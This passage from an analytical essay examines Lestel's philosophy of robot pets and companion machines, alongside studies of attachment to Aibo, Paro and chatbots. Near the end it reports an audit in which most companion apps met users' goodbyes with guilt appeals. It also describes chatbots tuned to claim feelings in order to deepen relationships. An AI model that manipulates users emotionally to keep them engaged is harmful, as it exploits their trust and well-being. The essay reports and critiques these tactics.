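Later work lends Lestel some support by suggesting that a machine doesn't need to look like a dog to matter to one. In *Companion dogs show signs of jealous behaviour toward non-living agents*, the machine was a remote-controlled car under a white plastic cover. In one condition, an experimenter gave it commands such as "Fetch it!" and petted and praised it when it obeyed. If dogs can be jealous of this machine, its place in their social world depends partly on how people treat it, which is close to what Lestel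 says about robots in human households.

### From a spell to a subject of study

Lestel gave very different advice about the turtle story in his two tellings. In 2011, he called the preference for artificial animals an "insidious spell" and one of the most dangerous developments in modern technology. He linked it to the loss of species. He also cited Gary Paul Nabhan's research among indigenous peoples in the southwestern United States, in which more than half of the children surveyed had never spent more than half an hour at a time in a natural environment.

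He then suggested, in a hypothesis he called "quite terrifying", that the teenagers' minds might be working properly and adapting to a world in which natural animals have almost disappeared. People who are content with artificial turtles would have little reason to save the real ones. In *The Animality to Come*, Lestel says that we could worry about this same preference, but that it is better to understand the new kinds of being behind it.

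The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because understanding something doesn't mean approving of it. Lestel also keeps some of his concern in the later essay. Near the end, he asks which species will manage to live with which machines, and which will disappear because they fail to. In the 2011 essay, he proposed "connective" techniques that would bring humans closer to nature, rather than giving up technology and returning to the past, which he considered unacceptable to most people.

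Still, his attitude changed. In 2011 he thought that people should not invite "rather primitive artifacts" into their intimate lives, where the machines might wreck something fragile. In the later essay he mocks Turkle for much the same worry. He doesn't say what persuaded him, and he reports no improvement in biodiversity that could explain the change.

In the August 2012 interview, which falls between the two texts, Lestel expresses both attitudes. He tells Estebanez that humans are losing the arrangements with animals through which they became human. He then calls the new arrangements with machines "extremely interesting" and wonders whether people could return to the animal through technology.

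Estebanez objects that more and more people have pets. Lestel agrees, but replies that pets have become family members and are losing much of their otherness. He adds that artifacts are replacing animals in countries such as Japan, and that in a few years companion machines will outnumber animals. The context suggests that this prediction is about Japan, though his wording also allows a wider claim.

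He gives no figures and doesn't define a companion machine, so the forecast is hard to check. The result depends heavily on which machines count. Nachez (2007), in *L'animal domestique en questions* ("The domestic animal in question"), reports that Sony had sold about 50,000 Aibos by the end of 2001, which is tiny compared with the millions of dogs in Japan alone. Bandai said that it had sold more than 21 million Tamagotchis worldwide in under a year. If every Tamagotchi counts, machines may have outnumbered pets in some places long before Lestel spoke, though people soon stopped using most of them.

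These sales figures are old and worldwide, so they can't show whether the forecast has come true. A fair test would compare the number of robots that Japanese households regularly use today with the number of living pets they keep. Without that comparison, the forecast is weak evidence that machines are displacing animals.

Nachez suggests a more plausible way for robots to displace animals than Lestel's spell. Robot pets offer company without the constraints of caring for a living thing, so people who get used to them might drift away from animals without feeling any loss. He interviewed sixteen people: twelve owners of the talking toy Furby and two couples with an Aibo. That is enough to raise the possibility but far too few to show that it is happening. Even if people did keep fewer pets, it would not follow that there would be fewer wild species.

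### What a dog needs and what it gives back

The convenience of robots is also the clearest objection to comparing them with pets. Lestel notes that Zhu Zhu Pets never need cleaning and never die. A real hamster's needs are a nuisance to its owner, but the hamster suffers if they are not met. An Aibo left in a cupboard for a month does not suffer as a neglected dog would.

In *Robotisation du travail et compétition symbolique entre les espèces* ("The robotisation of work and symbolic competition between species"), Thessard (2021) makes the related point that pets have plans of their own. A dog follows its owner around the house because it wants something, such as a walk or a treat, and what it wants is sometimes inconvenient. People may keep a dog for company, but it exists independently of their plans for it. Thessard doubts that a machine could simulate all this, and says that a machine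 that did would no longer be simulating life but would really be alive.

Her argument makes Lestel's remark about pets a problem for his view of robots. If dogs lose their otherness when they become members of the family, Aibo has even less otherness to lose, since its owner can choose its name, gender and eye colour and reset its development at any time. Lestel could answer that a robot is other in a stranger way, because nobody is sure what it is, but a robot can puzzle people without wanting anything.

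Dogs also form attachments to people, and researchers can study these by observing the dogs' behavior. In *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001) observed 60 shelter dogs in a version of the Strange Situation Test, in which a familiar person and a stranger come and go. Forty of the dogs had previously spent three ten-minute sessions with a handler. Researchers could give an Aibo the same test, but if it ran to the door when its owner left, that would mainly be evidence of how Sony had programmed it.

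Klumpe and colleagues compared how people bond with dogs and with robots. Nineteen female students each had twelve sessions of petting, play and commands with a Labrador over one month and twelve with a recent model of Aibo over another, in random order. They reported clearly stronger attachment to the dogs in a direct comparison, although a fuller statistical model found no significant effect. The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in the students' urine before and after some sessions. By the end, the change in oxytocin over a session favoured the dogs, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The students answered that a companion robot could not be as good as a companion dog in 79 per cent of 38 responses, some of which came from the same students at different times.

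The results support the description "not quite the same as a dog's" and suggest a wide gap. They are less decisive about Lestel's theory, because nobody in the study lived with a dog or robot they were paired with. The Labradors were detection dogs that lived in university kennels, and the researchers wiped each Aibo's memory before it met a new student. A month of appointments provides much less than the shared history that Lestel thinks makes a robot more than a machine.

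### Darling's working animals

Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, also uses animals as a model for robots, but for a different purpose. Thessard quotes from her book *The New Breed* (2021), in which she points out that people have long used animals for work, as weapons and for companionship. Like robots, animals can sense, decide, act and learn, and they perceive the world differently from us. Darling argues that people who used animals in these ways "have not replaced, but rather supplemented" their own skills and relationships. She wants readers to stop picturing robots as substitute humans and to look for ways to combine different talents.

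Darling's comparison is easier to defend than Lestel's because it requires less of the robot. An ox and a robot can both extend a farmer's abilities, whether or not either cares about the farmer. Her comparison also covers the functional machines that Lestel sets aside. But it does little to explain why a child would refuse to exchange one Aibo for another, which is the kind of case that interests Lestel.

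Darling's reassurance also doesn't address Lestel's old worry about animals. It is meant for humans, who kept their place when they put animals to work, but machines have sometimes displaced animals. Horses pulled carts and ploughs for thousands of years, and most people stopped keeping them once engines could do the work.

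## What he thinks follows for living with robots

Lestel gives hardly any rules for living with robots. He recommends a hospitable attitude towards them, but the way he describes their effect on people sounds more like a trap. Both the attitude and the effect depend on a person's desire for the machine to be alive, and most of the difficulties in his ethics come from that.

### Two senses of ethics

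Lestel's case for a more hospitable ethics begins in *The Animality to Come*, where he complains that European thinkers have admitted only selected beings to the ethical community. He says other traditions have been more generous and have included ants or a whole mountain. Relying on an essay by John Llewelyn, he reads the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas as holding that I can be responsible only towards creatures that can have responsibilities themselves. Lestel objects that this decides too early who belongs, when robot pets and genetically altered rabbits keep changing the range of possible members.

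He then distinguishes two kinds of ethics. Ethics 1 concerns how people should act towards others, while ethics 2 is a practice through which they come to regard others as others. In ethics 2, good behaviour comes before recognition, the reverse of the usual order. If people act ethically towards robot animals, Lestel writes, they "might end up conceiving them as others". For example, if parents forbid a child to kick the family's Aibo and everyone gets used to stepping round it, the family may find after a year that they treat it as somebody, without anyone having argued that they should.

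Lestel suggests that people construct their own identity through ethical relations. This is close to an old argument for kindness to animals, that cruelty hardens the person who commits it. But Lestel goes further, because in ethics 2, how people treat a robot also changes what it is to those who live with it.

Ethics 2 needs some content from ethics 1 to get started, and Lestel supplies none for robots. Treating a dog well means feeding it, walking it and not frightening it, but it is much less clear what treating an Aibo well would involve if its affects are simulated. Such care may also teach us less about a robot than about an animal. Someone who starts looking after hens will probably notice preferences they had overlooked, but people who start being considerate to an Aibo may come to see it differently without having noticed anything new.

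The psychology has some experimental support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous and ready to claim feelings of its own. On a scale from tool to friend, people who talked to the warmer versions rated their chatbot about 14 points closer to friend, though the average rating was still nearer to tool. They also became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such shift.

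The machines in this study were chatbots, which Lestel does not discuss in his account of ethics 2, and nobody asked the participants to treat them ethically. Still, the result makes it more plausible that repeated dealings with a machine change what people take it for. It also raises a problem for Lestel, because the researchers changed people's minds by changing the machine's manner. Whoever controls that manner may have more influence over the outcome than the person practising the ethics.

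### Hospitality instead of rights

In the 2017 article, Lestel describes the same attitude as hospitality, or giving the machine a place in our world. He recommends a "positive non-intervention", which he likens to the Taoist idea of *wu wei*, and thinks Westerners find it hard because their culture looks down on passivity. He gives no domestic example, but this might mean letting an Aibo wander the house without constantly ordering it to do tricks. He also asks whether societies are ready to give robots a place where they can "make real choices", a question he prefers to whether robots have an inner life.

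Lestel is dismissive of robot rights. He says that simply applying the framework of human rights to robots is no more satisfying than the engineers' view of them as mere machines, and that on some subjects reasonable answers are "completely crazy". He doesn't spell out the argument, but the rest of the article suggests one. Asking whether a robot qualifies for human rights assumes that it already has a settled nature, which we can check against a list that people wrote for themselves. The engineers make the same assumption but reach the opposite verdict.

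This objection works against only some defenders of robot rights. Philosophers such as Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel base a robot's moral standing on its relations with people, so someone can share Lestel's starting point and still take the question of rights seriously.

Unlike hospitality, rights can also protect those no household has taken in. A stray dog can still suffer, and a law against cruelty protects it. If robots ever came to have interests of their own, the ones in a warehouse would need protection as much as the ones in a living room. Lestel's argument is stronger if he means that legal status doesn't create a shared life, as with the robot Sophia, whose Saudi citizenship did not give it a household.

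### The casino as a model

In the same article, Lestel introduces the libidinal machine, which arouses and manipulates desire. His model comes from Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist who studied gamblers in Las Vegas but does not use the term herself. Schüll (2005) describes in *Digital Gambling* how manufacturers replaced the slot machine's reels and levers with screens and buttons in the 1970s and added microprocessors in the 1980s.

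In Lestel's account of her study, these machines help put gamblers into "the zone", a dissociated state in which they lose track of time, money, their surroundings and their own bodies. Players must be alone and uninterrupted, play fast and at a steady rhythm, and have choices to make, even if the casino has rigged them. Speed is especially important because it makes players feel in control. Money turns into credit, which they value because it lets them stay at the machine longer.

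MIT News describes one of the gamblers Schüll met, a hotel worker called Mollie who spent whole paychecks on two-day video poker binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She told Schüll she played to stay in the "machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win.

Lestel thinks social robots have aroused and manipulated desire from the beginning. He writes that a robot is credible partly because it can "intoxicate us with our care for it". But he warns that applying Schüll's analysis directly to robots would be dangerous, and takes from it only the hypothesis that a certain kind of robotics can be engineered to capture affects and desires.

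He doesn't say what the danger is. One difference between the gambler's zone and attachment to a robot is that the zone contains no "you". Mollie wants everything else to disappear, including other people, whereas the child who refuses a replacement Aibo wants this particular Aibo. The casino therefore illustrates captured desire well, but it is a poor model for the encounter between two points of view, on which Lestel bases the rest of his theory. A casino also makes money for as long as Mollie keeps playing, while a company that sells a robot outright has less to gain from its owner's continued use. The comparison fits better if the company charges a subscription.

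Lestel draws from the casino the idea that a living being might be an agent that "squats the affectivity of another living being". This is hard to reconcile with hospitality, because a squatter, unlike a guest, moves in without the owner's invitation. But Lestel also says that the desire for a living machine is never simply given and is "already a sophisticated construct". If the robot's makers helped to construct that desire, it is unclear how far the invitation was the owner's own.

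### Emotional traps and connective techniques

Lestel was less neutral in 2011, when he said that relational artifacts were better regarded as "emotional traps" than as simple machines. He took up Sherry Turkle's observation that people become attached to what they feed, and added that they may become even more attached to what they pretend to feed. He thought people form deep relationships too easily, so nobody has to deceive them. He also thought Facebook was changing friendship in ways that made it easier for artifacts to take part.

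Turkle thought machines shouldn't say things they cannot understand, such as "I love you", but Lestel preferred to put the limit on users. In his warning about primitive artifacts, he said users should not "sell out" the rich meaning of what makes them human to let such machines into the "frail ecosystems" of their intimate lives. Even when he was most alarmed, he placed the responsibility on the people who let the machines in and said nothing about what the companies owed them.

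By 2017 Lestel still says that social robots are a trap for our desire, but he also writes that a person can bring a robot into a "technical-psychic trap" that produces feelings in that person, within a plan the person has constructed. This makes the owner sound partly responsible for the trap. That may be true of an artist or a roboticist, but an elderly person whose nursing home has bought a Paro has done very little to construct such a plan.

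Lestel's remedy in 2011 was "connective" techniques, which tie people to nature. He thought doing nothing would be suicidal, and more technology of the same kind would only detach people further from the world. His models were indigenous techniques, including shamanic and meditative ones, which he wanted readers to count as real technologies. He named no machine that would qualify and said the change would take "a genuine revolution of civilization", so his proposal gives robot designers little guidance.

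*The Animality to Come* has a better example, although Lestel doesn't call it connective. In 1999, the artist Eduardo Kac put a robot bat among the real bats in a cave at Rotterdam zoo. Visitors could experience the cave through the robot, with a simulation of bat sonar. The robot directed people's attention to living animals, and nobody had to become fond of it. A robot pet could conceivably do something similar, for instance by preparing a nervous child to meet a real dog, but most robot pets direct attention to themselves.

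### Existential capitalism and the CNRS opinion

Lestel's most recent criticism is about the market for companion robots. According to AIPHI's summary of his October 2025 talk, the companions sold under "existential capitalism" are "designed to console us for being only human". The wording is that of AIPHI, which organised the talk, and does not appear in Lestel's own abstract, so the exact phrase is weak evidence of his view. The idea fills a gap in his earlier work, which discusses at length how people come to desire a machine but rarely mentions that somebody profits from that desire. But consolation for being human is a strange description of what most buyers want, since someone who buys a companion robot after a bereavement, for example, probably wants consolation for being alone.

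COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, offered a more practical response to attachment in its 2024 opinion, *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots*. The committee counts chatbots as social robots. It lists Lestel, whose stay in Tokyo the CNRS funded, among the eleven people it consulted, but doesn't report what he told it.

In *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), COMETS says that users develop the illusion of an intimate, trusting relationship with the machine. The committee accepts that such bonds may ease loneliness or encourage patients to take their medicine, but its concerns include dependence, manipulation, the loss of private data and withdrawal from other people. It admits that the evidence does not yet allow clear conclusions, so it asks for large, long-term studies in realistic settings and an observatory to collect data. It also asks public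 researchers to be vigilant about their own work, since companies can use it to make robots more engaging.

COMETS has difficulty justifying the word "illusion". The committee endorses earlier advice that makers should tell users they are dealing with a machine, but it also says that people who already know this still tend to form a bond. If so, telling them can't be enough to prevent attachment. Lestel's account fits these users better because he never thought that attachment depended on a factual mistake. Cynthia Breazeal's sense of loss over Kismet is a clear counterexample to a COMETS footnote, which suggests that researchers who build such machines seem to be shielded from attachment because they know how the machines work.

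On the other hand, COMETS asks who builds these machines, what they want from users and what happens to users over several years. Lestel barely touches on these questions, which matter more for policy than whether "illusion" is the right word. The two positions are also closer than they look. Both compare robots to fetishes and religious icons, and COMETS wants researchers to study the conditions for "conviviality" between humans and robots, which is close to asking how a hybrid community could work.

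### Evidence on dependence and loneliness

Some of the studies COMETS wanted now exist, mostly about chatbots. They can test the mechanisms behind Lestel's warnings, but not his views on chatbots, which these texts do not describe.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues bears on his hypothesis that engineers can capture desire. They distinguished liking a chatbot from wanting it, which they measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at parting was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month. This is a mild version of Mollie's predicament, in which the wish to continue outlasts the enjoyment. A month of conversation with these versions had no discernible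 effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions. The design had a smaller effect, with about one extra person showing this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. The researchers found that the most intensely relationship-seeking version put people off, whereas a higher dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence. They suggest that the main risk for most people may be that chatbots take time from healthier activities. This supports Lestel's caution about the casino as well as his hypothesis.

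Other evidence separates attachment from compulsion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. It notes that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the trial.

Lestel's 2011 warning about frail intimate ecosystems needs evidence from ordinary life over a longer period. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using the chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link.

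The result fits Lestel's warning, but the effects are small and the direction of causation is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with others only in the second survey, so they can't show whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They also lost 63 per cent of the original participants, mostly because these people had left the recruitment site, and could only partly correct for the loss.

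The findings for companion robots in care homes are more encouraging. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which Paro reduced agitation and improved mood in people with dementia when staff ran structured sessions rather than leaving the robot out for anyone to use. This agrees with Lestel's view that a robot comes to life only in a suitable setting. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the staff.

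### What his ethics leaves undecided

Lestel does not say who should be allowed to design a machine so that people become attached to it. A nurse who runs sessions with Paro and a company that adjusts a robot's manner to keep its subscribers both arrange encounters with a machine, and his concept of the libidinal machine covers both. One could distinguish them by asking whether the designer gains when the user can't stop using the machine. Lestel's discussion of casinos provides the basis for this test, but he doesn't apply it to robots.

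He also doesn't say what makers owe their users, although his premise that attachment to robots is real has consequences for them. If he is right, a company can cause a real loss by withdrawing spare parts or deleting a robot's memory. COMETS mentions soldiers who wanted their damaged mine-clearing robots repaired and not replaced, much like the child with the Aibo. If such attachment is real, makers would owe these people repairs, or at least plenty of warning, whereas if it were only an illusion, telling the truth about the product might be enough.

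His later vocabulary also makes manipulation hard to criticise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals. COMETS's principles rule out such tactics. But Lestel defines insurrectionary machines by their frictions with humans, and a companion that makes it hard to leave creates friction. His definition doesn't distinguish friction that helps a shared life develop from friction that only keeps a customer.

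In the 2011 essay, Lestel comes closest to saying when a bond with a machine should be discouraged. He implies that a machine is harmful if it draws people away from other living beings. By that standard, a Paro that gets a withdrawn resident talking to her neighbours is welcome, while a companion that replaces a teenager's friends is harmful. The standard is less useful for someone who has no friends and cannot keep a pet. Lestel doesn't discuss such a person, and in the later texts he never describes a bad bond with a machine.
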